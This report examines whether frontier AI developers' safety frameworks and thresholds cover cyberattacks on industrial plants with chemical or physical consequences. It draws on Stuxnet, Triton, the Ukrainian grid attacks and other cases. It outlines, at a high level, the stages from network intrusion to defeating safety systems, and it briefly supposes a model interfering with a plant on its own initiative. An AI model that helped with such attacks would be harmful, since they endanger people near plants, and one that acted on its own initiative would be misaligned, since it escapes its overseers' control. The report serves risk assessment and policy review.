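# Cyber-physical harm in frontier AI risk frameworks: who covers digital attacks with physical or chemical consequences

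## What cyber-physical harm is and how AI risk is divided into domains

Cyber-physical harm is death, injury, physical damage or the loss of an essential service caused by interference with computers. Examples include a wrecked turbine, a power cut and a contaminated water supply. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the severe risks they watch for. Most of these policies put computer attacks in one category and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats in another, and a computer attack with chemical consequences does not obviously belong to either.

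An intruder could use an AI model to break into the network of a chemical plant that stores chlorine, reach the small computers that run the pumps and valves, and cause a release that drifts over the neighbouring streets. The intruder would not need to make a weapon, buy ingredients or enter a laboratory, because the plant already holds large quantities of chlorine for ordinary industrial use. Should the developer's hacking specialists or its chemical weapons specialists assess this risk before the model is released?

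Either team could reasonably consider the case the other's responsibility. The hacking specialists may never have dealt with toxic gas, and the chemists may check only for help with making chemicals. Deciding which team should handle it requires some knowledge of what would prevent an intruder from releasing the gas.

### How a plant is controlled

Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure in a tank and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a valve, breaker or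 motor, which changes the process. The loop then repeats, and each cycle may take a few milliseconds or a few minutes.

In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Engineers can rewrite its program from a workstation. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change set points. Their information about the plant comes largely through the same computers that run it, so an intruder who controls those computers may be able to falsify what operators see as well as disrupt the process.

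Plants with dangerous processes often add a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves and shuts the plant down when it leaves safe limits. Engineers traditionally kept the SIS physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate or combine them in a single product. Plants also have protections behind the SIS that contain no software, so an intruder cannot reprogram them. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) list pressure relief valves, dikes that hold a spill, and the placing of hazardous equipment at a distance in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*.

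So someone who has stolen an office worker's password is still several steps from a release:

- The intruder has to cross from the office network to the plant network. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewalls or one-way gateways between them and separate accounts on each side, in which case the stolen password is useless beyond the boundary.
- On the far side is unfamiliar equipment, some of it with proprietary protocols, that calls for different skills from office hacking.
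- The intruder has to understand the process well enough to make it dangerous. Clumsy interference is more likely to stop production than to poison anyone.
- The safety system has to fail, or the intruder has to disable it.
- The mechanical protections have to be missing, too small for the event or somehow bypassed.

In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi refinery, the intruders were in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to investigators cited by Jeffries and colleagues.

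Many real plants fall short of this design. Stouffer and colleagues report that cheap standard networking has replaced older isolated, proprietary equipment, making plant systems easier to reach from outside. These systems also stay in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers, and operators cannot simply restart them to install a security fix because the process has to keep running. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a US House subcommittee, singles out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He says skilled attackers used to find such targets not worth the effort, but that this is likely to change as AI automates more of the work.

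The number of steps varies from plant to plant, and a model might help with only some of them. Evidence that a model can break into an office network is relevant to the early steps, but it doesn't show whether the model can help someone understand how a chlorine tank works.

### How developers sort severe risks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe AI risks it tracks and what it does when a model becomes capable of causing such harm. The first appeared in late 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

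These frameworks leave out most of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for inclusion: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it may be sudden or irreversible. A toxic release has the last feature. Whether it has the others depends on the plant, the surrounding population and how much the model contributes.

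A risk domain is a category that a framework uses to sort the risks it covers. In METR's December 2025 table, nearly every company had some form of cyber domain, but the weapons domains varied. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon listed all four parts of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Meta and OpenAI listed only chemical and biological risks; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its domains "Tracked Categories". G42 and Magic listed biological threats but not chemical ones. A chlorine release therefore could not have come under a chemical domain at G42, nor a sabotaged reactor under a nuclear domain at Meta.

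The lists also change, and one company may have two at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, has four categories: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as set out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The older *Preparedness Framework* remains in force, so readers have to check both documents to see what OpenAI covers.

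A threshold is a stated level of capability or harm at which a framework or law requires action. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the capability that triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards from the standard a model must then meet before release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and set the triggering level at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm that way. The method is sensible, but if the analysts overlook a path, such as an attack through a plant's controllers, no threshold will reflect it.

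A developer can act on a threshold without proof that a model has crossed it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. "Critical" is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

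Most thresholds for misuse are based on uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve with a model over what they could achieve without it. Uplift therefore depends on which tools the attacker is assumed to have without the model. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools of 2021. Microsoft, as the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025, compares its model with the tools and information available now, including other companies' freely downloadable models. A comparison with the present has a weakness the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little to what the last one allowed, and the total keeps growing even though no single addition crosses a threshold.

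A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power, aviation and railways have used safety cases for years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI models. The argument may be that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that safeguards prevent it, or that the model could do it but reliably will not. When a model has reached one of Google's critical levels, the company uses a safety case to judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

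### Why developers split the argument, and what the split assumes

Nobody writes a single argument that a model is safe in every respect. Goemans and colleagues thought such an argument was infeasible at the time, so they made a separate case for each domain.

AI risk is divided into domains partly because they require different expertise, such as microbiology or network intrusion. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Specialists in different fields may also hardly know each other. Case Lackner and Kara found little contact between AI developers and nuclear security experts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025). Their centre in Vienna joined the Frontier Model Forum that year to bring the two groups together.

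Tests for biological and cyber risk also differ. According to METR, Anthropic has assessed biological risk by measuring how much a model helps novices and how accurately it answers questions about laboratory work. Cyber evaluators have a model work on vulnerable software or operate in a simulated network. Safeguards differ as well. A developer loses little by refusing almost everyone detailed help with a nerve agent, but it cannot refuse everyone help with finding software flaws, because the people who repair the flaws need the same help. As Meserole described to the subcommittee, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with programmes that give trusted defenders access to these capabilities.

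Splitting the argument by domain assumes that developers have identified every major domain and that the risks, each acceptable alone, are still acceptable when added together. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes this assumption as a separate claim that developers must support. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, or on the hazard analyses that engineers use to work out how a system can fail. Google writes that it continues to look for further domains.

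But a framework can list both cyber and CBRN and still miss the chlorine release, because the release starts in one domain and ends in the other. Each team may even base its safety argument on an obstacle that capabilities in the other domain would remove. The chemists may reason that an attacker would struggle to make and transport a toxic agent, but the attacker doesn't need to do either when the plant has tonnes of it on site. The cyber team may reason that an attacker inside the network would not know which process to disturb, but the same model could help with that if it is good at chemical engineering. Both arguments could be sound within their own domains while the model remained dangerous.

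Nuclear security gives the best-documented example of a path that straddles the line between risk domains. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum named two outcomes as the worst: theft of material that could go into a bomb, and sabotage of a facility that releases radiation. Sabotage requires neither a bomb nor stolen material. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) notes that some knowledge in biology or chemistry is dangerous in itself, whereas the danger to a nuclear plant is hard to separate from the danger to critical infrastructure in general. The Forum nonetheless includes the targeting of facilities that process nuclear or radiological material in its description of its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. It thus treats this path as part of its nuclear work, even though much of the skill involved is not specifically nuclear.

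The example is limited evidence about purely digital attacks, because Case Lackner and Kara judge that an attacker would probably still need to physically enter the highest-risk nuclear facilities. They expect AI to help most before that, in choosing a target and planning. A chlorine tank at a small waterworks may be far less protected.

### Three kinds of gap

A harm path can drop out of a framework in different ways, and the repair differs with each.

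- A scope gap exists when no domain's definition includes the harm path. Example: the cyber domain covers only stolen or destroyed data, the chemical domain covers only the making of weapons, and the chlorine release is in neither.
- A measurement gap exists when a domain includes the path, but its way of counting harm misses the physical consequences. Example: the cyber domain includes attacks on plants but adds up only financial losses, so the people who breathed the gas do not enter the total.
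- A testing gap exists when a domain includes and counts the path, but no evaluation tests a model on it. Example: the developer accepts that the release would be a catastrophe and tests the model only on office networks.

Better drafting closes a scope gap. Closing a measurement gap requires a different unit of harm, and closing a testing gap requires an experiment, probably with engineers who know the process and with industrial equipment or a good simulation of it. Broad wording such as "attacks on critical infrastructure" can close the scope gap without closing the other two.

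Checking a framework therefore takes several steps. To find a scope gap, one has to trace the path from intrusion to injury, then compare it with the definitions in developers' policies and in law. To find a testing gap, one has to review the record of what evaluators have had models do. To find a measurement gap, one has to estimate the deaths and damage that a plausible attack would cause and check whether the thresholds account for them.

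An AI system that operates a plant can also cause a release by mistake, without an attacker. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between risks from failures or weaknesses in AI that operators install in infrastructure and risks from malicious use of AI against it. European Security & Defence's *Doomsday or business as usual* (2024) counts accidental chemical and radiological releases under AI control as a CBRN matter, and notes that industrial regulators and standards bodies are already working on them. The concept of uplift doesn't apply to such accidents, because nobody is trying to do harm. The relevant questions are whether the system is reliable enough for the job and whether the plant's other protections hold when it errs. The Frontier Model Forum and Case Lackner and Kara both excluded AI installed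 in nuclear facilities from their work on misuse.

Developers do not always set the same boundaries between domains. OpenAI's CBRN category mentions accidents as well as attacks, and a model that interfered with an industrial plant on its own initiative might also count as a loss of control risk.

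## Drawing the path from intrusion to physical harm

A reviewer checking whether a framework covers an attack on a plant needs the attack written out in stages, each specific enough to test whether an AI model helps with it. "A hacker uses AI to release chlorine" is too coarse for that. Analysts of industrial attacks have had a staged model since 2015. The attacks that took place before investigators began to report AI assistance are few enough to go through almost one by one.

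### From two stages to six

In 2011 three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides a network intrusion into steps so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. The model fitted office networks better than factories. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) kept it as a first stage and added a second stage.

In the first stage, the intruder researches the target, breaks in, sets up a channel for sending commands, and gathers information. This looks much like espionage against a bank. In the second stage, the intruder uses the information to build an attack on one particular plant, tests it on similar or identical equipment, and only then delivers it. A long time can pass between the stages. Defenders rarely see the development work, because only a brazen attacker would do it on the victim's live equipment.

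Assante and Lee added the second stage because every plant is different, and an intruder who doesn't know a plant's equipment, layout and safety design cannot predict what a false command will do. Causing damage on purpose while keeping the ability to strike again is harder still.

Assante and Lee's model ends when the attack is carried out. A risk assessment also has to cover the resulting harm to people, such as those who breathe the gas or lose their heating. It should also treat learning the industrial process and defeating its protection systems as separate stages, for a total of six. The table lists what attackers have needed at each stage, based on the model and the cases described below.

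| Stage | Knowledge | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Who works for the target and its suppliers, and which of its computers face the internet | A stolen password, a badly configured firewall or a contractor's laptop | Ordinary computers and common hacking tools |
| Movement to the control network | Where the office and plant networks meet | An account that works on both sides, or a portable drive that staff carry across | Little beyond the first stage |
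| Learning the process | How the plant works and what its safe limits are | Engineering files, many of them on office computers; sometimes a human source | Little, unless the attacker has to experiment |
| Altering control | How engineers program that make of controller | An engineering workstation or an operator's screen | Matching controllers to test on |
| Defeating protection | What the safety system watches for, and which mechanical protections stand behind it | Safety controllers that accept changes over the network | Matching safety controllers; in one case a working replica of the process |
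| Physical consequence | Where people are, and what a release or an outage would do to them | None | None |

The last row is short because the attacker has finished by then. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the plant, the weather and the people nearby.

For a particular plant, a reviewer would replace these general entries with the plant's own details and note beside each one what would stop the attacker there. Some rows may not apply. Assante and Lee point out that an attacker can skip the break-in entirely if the operator has connected its controllers directly to the internet, or if a supplier has already lost the relevant files.

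Uplift depends on all six stages, because an attacker's chances of passing each one multiply. If an attacker has an even chance at each stage, one attempt in 64 will reach the end. A model that guarantees success at two stages raises this to one in 16. But if the attacker has no chance of passing one stage, help with the other five changes nothing. These numbers are only an illustration, since a team that is good at one stage is usually good at others and the stages are therefore not independent. Still, a developer that argues attackers will get stuck at a particular stage has to show that its model doesn't help them there.

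### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate the more useful form of uranium from the rest. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010, though the campaign had probably been running for several years. Langner (2013) reconstructed the campaign in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, using the malware's code and Iranian television footage of the plant.

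Natanz reportedly had no network connection to the outside world. Langner concludes that the attackers infected contractors' computers, and that the contractors unknowingly carried the malware inside on laptops and USB sticks. Getting into the facility and reaching the control network, which are separate stages in most attacks, happened in a single step here.

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of how the plant was built and run, and Langner argues that they could not have got it by studying network traffic and computer settings. He suspects that they drew on the people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's programme with doctored mechanical and electrical parts. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, an assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) write that if Natanz was the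 target, the attackers knew which equipment drove the centrifuges, even though the international inspectors who regularly visited the plant did not.

Langner found two attacks in the malware. The earlier and far more complex one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the later one changed the speed of the rotors. To alter the controllers, the attackers used features that the manufacturer had provided for legitimate engineers, rather than undiscovered software flaws. Testing whether a model can find software flaws would therefore be a poor measure of how much it could help at this stage.

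The plant also had a protection system, which isolated centrifuges when they began to fail. The pressure attack took over that system. The speed attack left it alone, although the attackers had already written the code needed to disable it.

Langner is confident that the attackers tested all this beforehand on real centrifuges as well as on computers. Centrifuges behave quite differently when empty, so the test must have used a working set of the Iranian model filled with real uranium hexafluoride. He considers such a test bed beyond the reach of criminals and terrorists.

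Albright and colleagues used inspectors' quarterly reports to assess the physical consequences. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Officials close to the inspectors put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, so the timing of the failures, many of them close together, is stronger evidence of sabotage than their number. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out bad manufacturing, and they could not confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment the malware searched for. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the same months but stayed well below what the centrifuges should have achieved.

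Three years later, Langner still had no information on how many controllers the malware had infected. He estimates that the campaign set Iran back two years. Neither he nor Albright and colleagues report any deaths or injuries.

Stuxnet is hard to assign to a risk domain. It targeted a nuclear facility to slow a nuclear programme, but nobody made or used a nuclear weapon, and the known damage was to machinery. It would fall under a nuclear domain that covers sabotage of nuclear sites, but not one that covers only help with building weapons. A cyber team would recognise it as destructive malware but could not have assessed the hardest part of the work, which needed people who understood centrifuges.

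### Triton: what happened

Triton, the 2017 attack on a Saudi refinery's safety system, is the closest precedent for a toxic release. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the plant was Petro Rabigh, a large refining and petrochemical complex, and the intruders entered through a badly configured firewall.

On 2 June their malware accidentally tripped one safety controller and stopped the refinery. Engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after seven days, so the intruders had two more months of undisturbed access. On 4 August six safety controllers shut the plant down again, this time for ten days, and the investigation uncovered the malware. Neither shutdown caused physical damage.

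Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which is hard to believe if the whole plant was down for ten days. In its reconstruction of the case, the energy news service E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or roughly a million dollars an hour. It also reports that part of the complex shut down, which may explain some of the difference. The figure is too unreliable to measure how serious Triton was.

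The plant shut down because its safety controllers worked as designed. Each controller runs the same logic on three processors and compares the results. When the intruders' changes failed a check between the processors, the controllers stopped the process as a precaution. The industrial security company Dragos explains in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the intruders could make these changes because the controllers' key switches were set to allow reprogramming.

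### Triton: what might have happened

After an intruder disables a safety system, the plant keeps running and its operators notice nothing. Harm follows only if pressure or temperature later leaves the safe range, either by accident or because the intruder has also altered the ordinary controls, and the plant does not shut down automatically.

Julian Gutmanis, who led the Saudi state oil company's investigation according to E&E News, described the worst case as an explosion or a release of hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that refineries routinely handle when removing sulfur from oil. In *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents*, the UK government likewise wrote that the malware could possibly have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas, with loss of life.

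How close the intruders came to causing physical harm is less clear. They had completed the first two stages of the path and were partway through defeating protection. Investigators inferred from this that the intruders could also have taken over the ordinary controls, but no published account shows that they did so or that they had worked out how to cause a release. Dragos thought that knowing how to cause a release was decisive. To cause physical destruction by tampering with a safety system, an attacker has to know at which point in the process the missing shutdown would matter, and there must be no mechanical protection behind it. Dragos doubted that anyone could identify that point purely by spying on a network. Shutting the plant down takes far less knowledge, and Dragos considered this the more likely result of an attack on a safety system.

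Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware could do what its makers intended, so the failure at the refinery was not inherent in the method. They expect the attackers to be working on a better version.

Governments have disagreed with some of the investigators about what the intruders were trying to do that August. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to quietly keep access to the safety controllers and wait for the right moment, which would make Triton preparation for a later attack. The British sanctions notice, which appears in the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2022), cites evidence that they inadvertently shut the plant down while attempting to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", which would make it a failed attempt at mass harm.

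Both governments blame the same Moscow institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. The security company FireEye had named it in 2018 with "high confidence", though it conceded that it had no specific evidence of who had built the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment, unsealed in March 2022, of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. Prosecutors allege, though no court has tested the claims, that the conspirators designed the malware to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to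 break into the systems of the company that owned them.

### Shorter paths

Industrial attacks that cut off a service are easier than attacks like Stuxnet and Triton, which make industrial attacks look very difficult. To cut off a service, the attacker can skip most of the steps between intrusion and physical harm.

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut the power to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine, in what the programme of the SANS Institute's *European ICS Security Summit* (2016) calls the first publicly known cyber attack on a grid to cause outages. Malware gave the intruders access, but they opened the breakers themselves, using the electricity companies' own control systems. Opening a breaker is a normal and safe operation, so they did not need to work out which conditions would damage a transformer, or to defeat a safety system. Because the outage came from open breakers, crews were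 able to restore power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

A year later attackers shut down a large substation north of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that Jeffries and colleagues describe as modular, customisable and written specifically for electrical equipment. The outage was smaller than the one in 2015, even though the malware was more advanced. Joe Slowik, an industrial security analyst, offered an explanation in 2019. He argued that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect the equipment, so that it would be damaged when engineers restored the power, but that mistakes in the code prevented this.

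In January 2024, an attack on a district heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather. The intruders had probably entered the network the previous spring. They made the heating controllers give false measurements, and the system began sending out cold water. The equipment was fairly simple, and nothing exploded or leaked. But two days without heat in that weather could kill an elderly person, and a framework that covered only explosions and toxic clouds would leave out this kind of harm.

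The German steel mill is harder to classify. Germany's federal office for information security reported in 2014 that intruders had used targeted emails to enter a steelworks' office network and had then moved into its production network. So many control components failed that the operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency said the intruders understood industrial processes as well as computers. It has never named the plant, and outsiders have been unable to establish whether the intruders meant to damage the furnace. If they didn't, the case shows that destruction doesn't always take careful planning. Assante and Lee allow for such accidents, noting that merely searching a control network for devices can disrupt communications that the process depends on.

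The 2021 incident at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been a cyberattack, which weakens any safety case that cites it as one. That February, the local sheriff announced that someone had taken remote control of a computer at the plant and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, more than a hundredfold. An operator watched it happen on the screen and put the setting back at once. News outlets around the world reported an attempted mass poisoning. Two years later, the former city manager said that it had probably been an employee's mistake, and the FBI said that it had not been able to confirm an intrusion. Even on the original account, the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone and would have gone through further checks on the way.

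At least one recent attempt was on a larger scale. Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, reports that Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for trying to shut down Poland's electricity grid. The attack failed, but British officials estimated that it could have cut off power to about 500,000 people in winter.

### Why severe harm has been rare

The list of intrusions is much longer. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that between 2012 and 2014 FSB officers planted malware called Havex on more than 17,000 devices, including controllers at power and energy companies. It also alleges that in a second campaign they targeted more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and organisations, and got into the business network of a nuclear power plant in Kansas. Assante and Lee, who studied Havex in detail, knew of no attack that followed from it.

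Some attacks may have gone unrecognised. The engineers at Petro Rabigh took the June shutdown for a mechanical fault, and if the intruders had stopped there, Triton would probably have been recorded as one. Iran expected its centrifuges to break, which would have made sabotage harder to notice. Misdiagnosis could hide some small incidents, but hardly a toxic cloud over a town, because a disaster of that size brings investigators. It therefore doesn't fully explain why people with so much access have done so little damage.

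One explanation is that the attackers did not know how to turn an intrusion into physical harm. Assante and Lee hold that a plant with properly separated networks is easier to defend than an office. Dragos similarly concluded that the Triton attack would be extremely hard to spread, because the malware would have to be adapted to each new plant, even one with the same controllers. Past failures support this explanation. Although both groups had time and money, Triton's makers set off the alarm twice, and the Kyiv attackers seem to have botched the ambitious half of their plan.

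The other explanation is that attackers who knew how to cause physical harm held back. In Langner's reading, Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed far more centrifuges than they did, but chose to cause gradual losses that would look like unreliable machinery. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and would soon have replaced any that were destroyed. Assante and Lee observe that spying on a control system is often more valuable than attacking it, and leaves the option of attacking later. E&E News writes that the outcome at Petro Rabigh "turned on the hackers' restraint", and reports that American intelligence officials told Congress that Russia, too, often has more to gain from keeping its access than from attacking.

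However, the evidence for restraint comes mostly from cases in which the attackers had a reason to stay hidden, so it is weak evidence of what they would do in a war or a crisis. The attempt on the Polish grid suggests that Russia's restraint had limits even well short of open war with Poland. If the British account of Triton is correct, the attackers at the refinery were not showing restraint when the plant shut down.

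The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different groups. Governments have the resources to learn a process and test an attack, but they usually have reasons not to use it. Groups with fewer scruples have mostly lacked the knowledge. Koroleva mentions one such group, Z-Pentest, a pro-Kremlin hacktivist group on the EU's sanctions list that has targeted Western water and energy utilities, and she attributes no serious physical damage to it. On this reading, the world has been safe from the worst attacks because no group has been both able and willing to carry them out. A model that helped less scrupulous groups learn process engineering would remove that protection, even if governments learned nothing new from it.

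Langner thought in 2013 that the protection was already weak. He accepted that Stuxnet took the resources of a state, but he attributed much of the effort to the attackers' own choices. He estimated that well over half the development effort went into hiding the attack, which someone who wanted publicity would not need to do. A secret enrichment plant is also an unusually difficult target. Ordinary power stations and chemical plants buy standard control systems from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows one plant knows much of the next. Programmers can also package an expert's work into tools for non-experts. He predicted that copies would almost certainly follow.

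More than a decade later, events have only partly supported Langner's view. Attacks did follow, but the culprits that governments have named for serious ones have generally been states. Langner admitted he could not explain why America's enemies had not already done what he considered feasible. He compared the question to asking why nobody had flown airliners into buildings before 2001.

Much of this disagreement is about how reliable an attack has to be. Assante and Lee say that attackers must test on matching equipment if they want a meaningful and reliable effect. Langner imagines an attacker who gives up reliability and compensates by hitting many easier targets. At a plant like Petro Rabigh, a crude attack will most likely end in a costly shutdown, as Triton did. At a site with no separate safety system and little mechanical protection, an equally crude attack could hurt someone, and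 the attacker would need to know much less about the process.

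## Checking whether developers' thresholds name the path

A model that stays below every threshold in a framework usually needs no further safety argument. Google accepts such a model for release because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats a model rated "moderate or lower" as safe for broad deployment without special safeguards. Both policies work only if the thresholds cover every serious risk. If none covers a cyberattack on an industrial plant, a model could greatly help the attackers and still pass.

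### Four questions to ask of a threshold

Most thresholds are a sentence or two long, so a reviewer can check them against an attack almost word by word. The reviewer can find most of the problems by asking four questions. The examples use the intruder at the chlorine plant.

- What act does the threshold cover? The intruder doesn't "create" or "develop" a weapon, but does "execute" an attack.
- What object does it cover? A pump controller is plainly a computer system. Chlorine in a tank is a toxic industrial chemical, meaning a poisonous substance held for ordinary industrial use, and whether it can be a "weapon" is open to argument.
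- Which actors does it cover? A threshold for novices leaves out skilled hackers who lack only knowledge of the process.
- What unit of harm does it use, and how much harm does it require? The unit may be deaths, money, lost data or an undefined "severe harm".

A threshold covers the attack only if all four of its answers fit. Suppose a chemical threshold measures harm in deaths but covers only the making of weapons, while a cyber threshold covers any intrusion but measures harm only in money. A reviewer can't combine the deaths from one with the intrusion from the other, so neither covers the chlorine release. A mismatch on the act, the object or the actor is a scope gap, and a mismatch on the harm is a measurement gap.

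In ordinary English, an attack on a waterworks through its computers is a cyberattack, so a threshold that covers "cyber attacks" without mentioning waterworks doesn't exclude it. But whoever applies the threshold has to decide whether the attack counts, and an assessor under pressure to release a model can read general wording narrowly. A reviewer should therefore note whether a framework includes the attack explicitly or only through general wording.

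Frameworks also contain a lot of text around the thresholds, such as lists of example skills and descriptions of tests. This text is useful evidence of how a developer understands its own threshold, but a mention of power grids in a passage about future research doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### Chemical thresholds and the making of weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the narrowest chemical wording. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. The other applies to a model that could replace the few experts who can develop new ones.

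An intruder who opens a valve at a waterworks has not created a weapon. One could argue that the intruder has "obtained" one by taking control of a chemical tank, since some legal definitions depend on the purpose for which someone uses a chemical. Anthropic doesn't define "weapon", so one can make this argument, but it is strained.

The required scale of harm is a bigger obstacle. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For newly developed weapons, the benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A chlorine release that killed several hundred people would fall far short of that.

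Meta's chemical and biological outcomes are also about weapons. They cover the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the production of more powerful ones by skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons. One scenario looks broader, because in it small groups learn to increase the impact of "otherwise low-impact attacks", with no mention of making anything. However, Meta lists it under the spread of weapons, and most of the skills it associates with that outcome are in chemistry and biology.

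Meta leaves radiological and nuclear risks out of its thresholds for now because it considers access to materials, not expert information, a "strong bottleneck". That argument is reasonable for building a bomb but doesn't apply to sabotaging a reactor, which already contains the material, just as a waterworks already has chlorine.

The lower of OpenAI's two levels for biological and chemical capabilities concerns help that would let a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. "Threat" is broader than "weapon", but "create" still leaves out the release of a chemical already on site. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for CBRN. That category is harder to read as covering only the making of weapons, because OpenAI mentions accidents as well as attacks in it.

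Google's wording is the widest of the four. Its CBRN domain covers help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. On a literal reading, someone who releases chlorine through a plant's controllers has executed a chemical threat, even without developing anything, so the release falls under both of Google's domains.

To meet the threshold, the model must help actors with low to medium resources, which fits a criminal or hacktivist group but not a government. It must also help them in "reference scenarios", which Google does not set out in the framework. If all of these scenarios involve making an agent in a laboratory, the broad definition of the domain will have no effect on the assessment.

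The domain Google assigns the release to also matters in practice. In April 2026 Google added a lower CBRN level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It has no such level for cyber, though it says it may add levels for other risks. Suppose its analysts judge a release that kills a few dozen people to be significant but not severe. A model that creates a material risk of such a release would require an assessment of safeguards if they treat the release as a chemical attack, but would cross no threshold if they treat it as a cyberattack.

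### Cyber thresholds and the harm they count

Cyber thresholds can cover physical harm as well as stolen data and lost money, and Meta's framework is the clearest example. All three of its cyber outcomes, even the one about online fraud, include "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Because of the "or", casualties alone satisfy this wording.

The rest of Meta's wording also fits an attack on a plant fairly well. Its first cyber scenario is the compromise of an "environment" whose security is typical for its class. A small waterworks would therefore count, even though its defences are much weaker than a bank's. Meta considers attackers of high or low skill, both states and other groups.

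Meta includes only catastrophic outcomes whose effects are either immediate or impossible to remedy. A toxic cloud has immediate effects, but the loss of an essential service meets this condition less clearly. The loss of heating in Lviv in 2024 endangered people gradually and lasted only about two days, so an assessor could reasonably conclude that it was too limited or too easy to remedy. An outage that lasted weeks across a whole region would be much harder to exclude.

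OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition applies across its *Preparedness Framework*, so a death caused by a cyberattack counts as much as one caused by a nerve agent. However, most releases from a single plant would probably not be large enough to meet the definition.

OpenAI has also described its High cyber level in plainer language, in a post on cyber resilience. A model at that level could either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist "enterprise or industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". Of the four companies' descriptions of cyber levels, this comes closest to the attacks on Natanz and Petro Rabigh. "Real-world effects" could include theft, but the word "industrial" suggests that OpenAI had more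 than office networks in mind.

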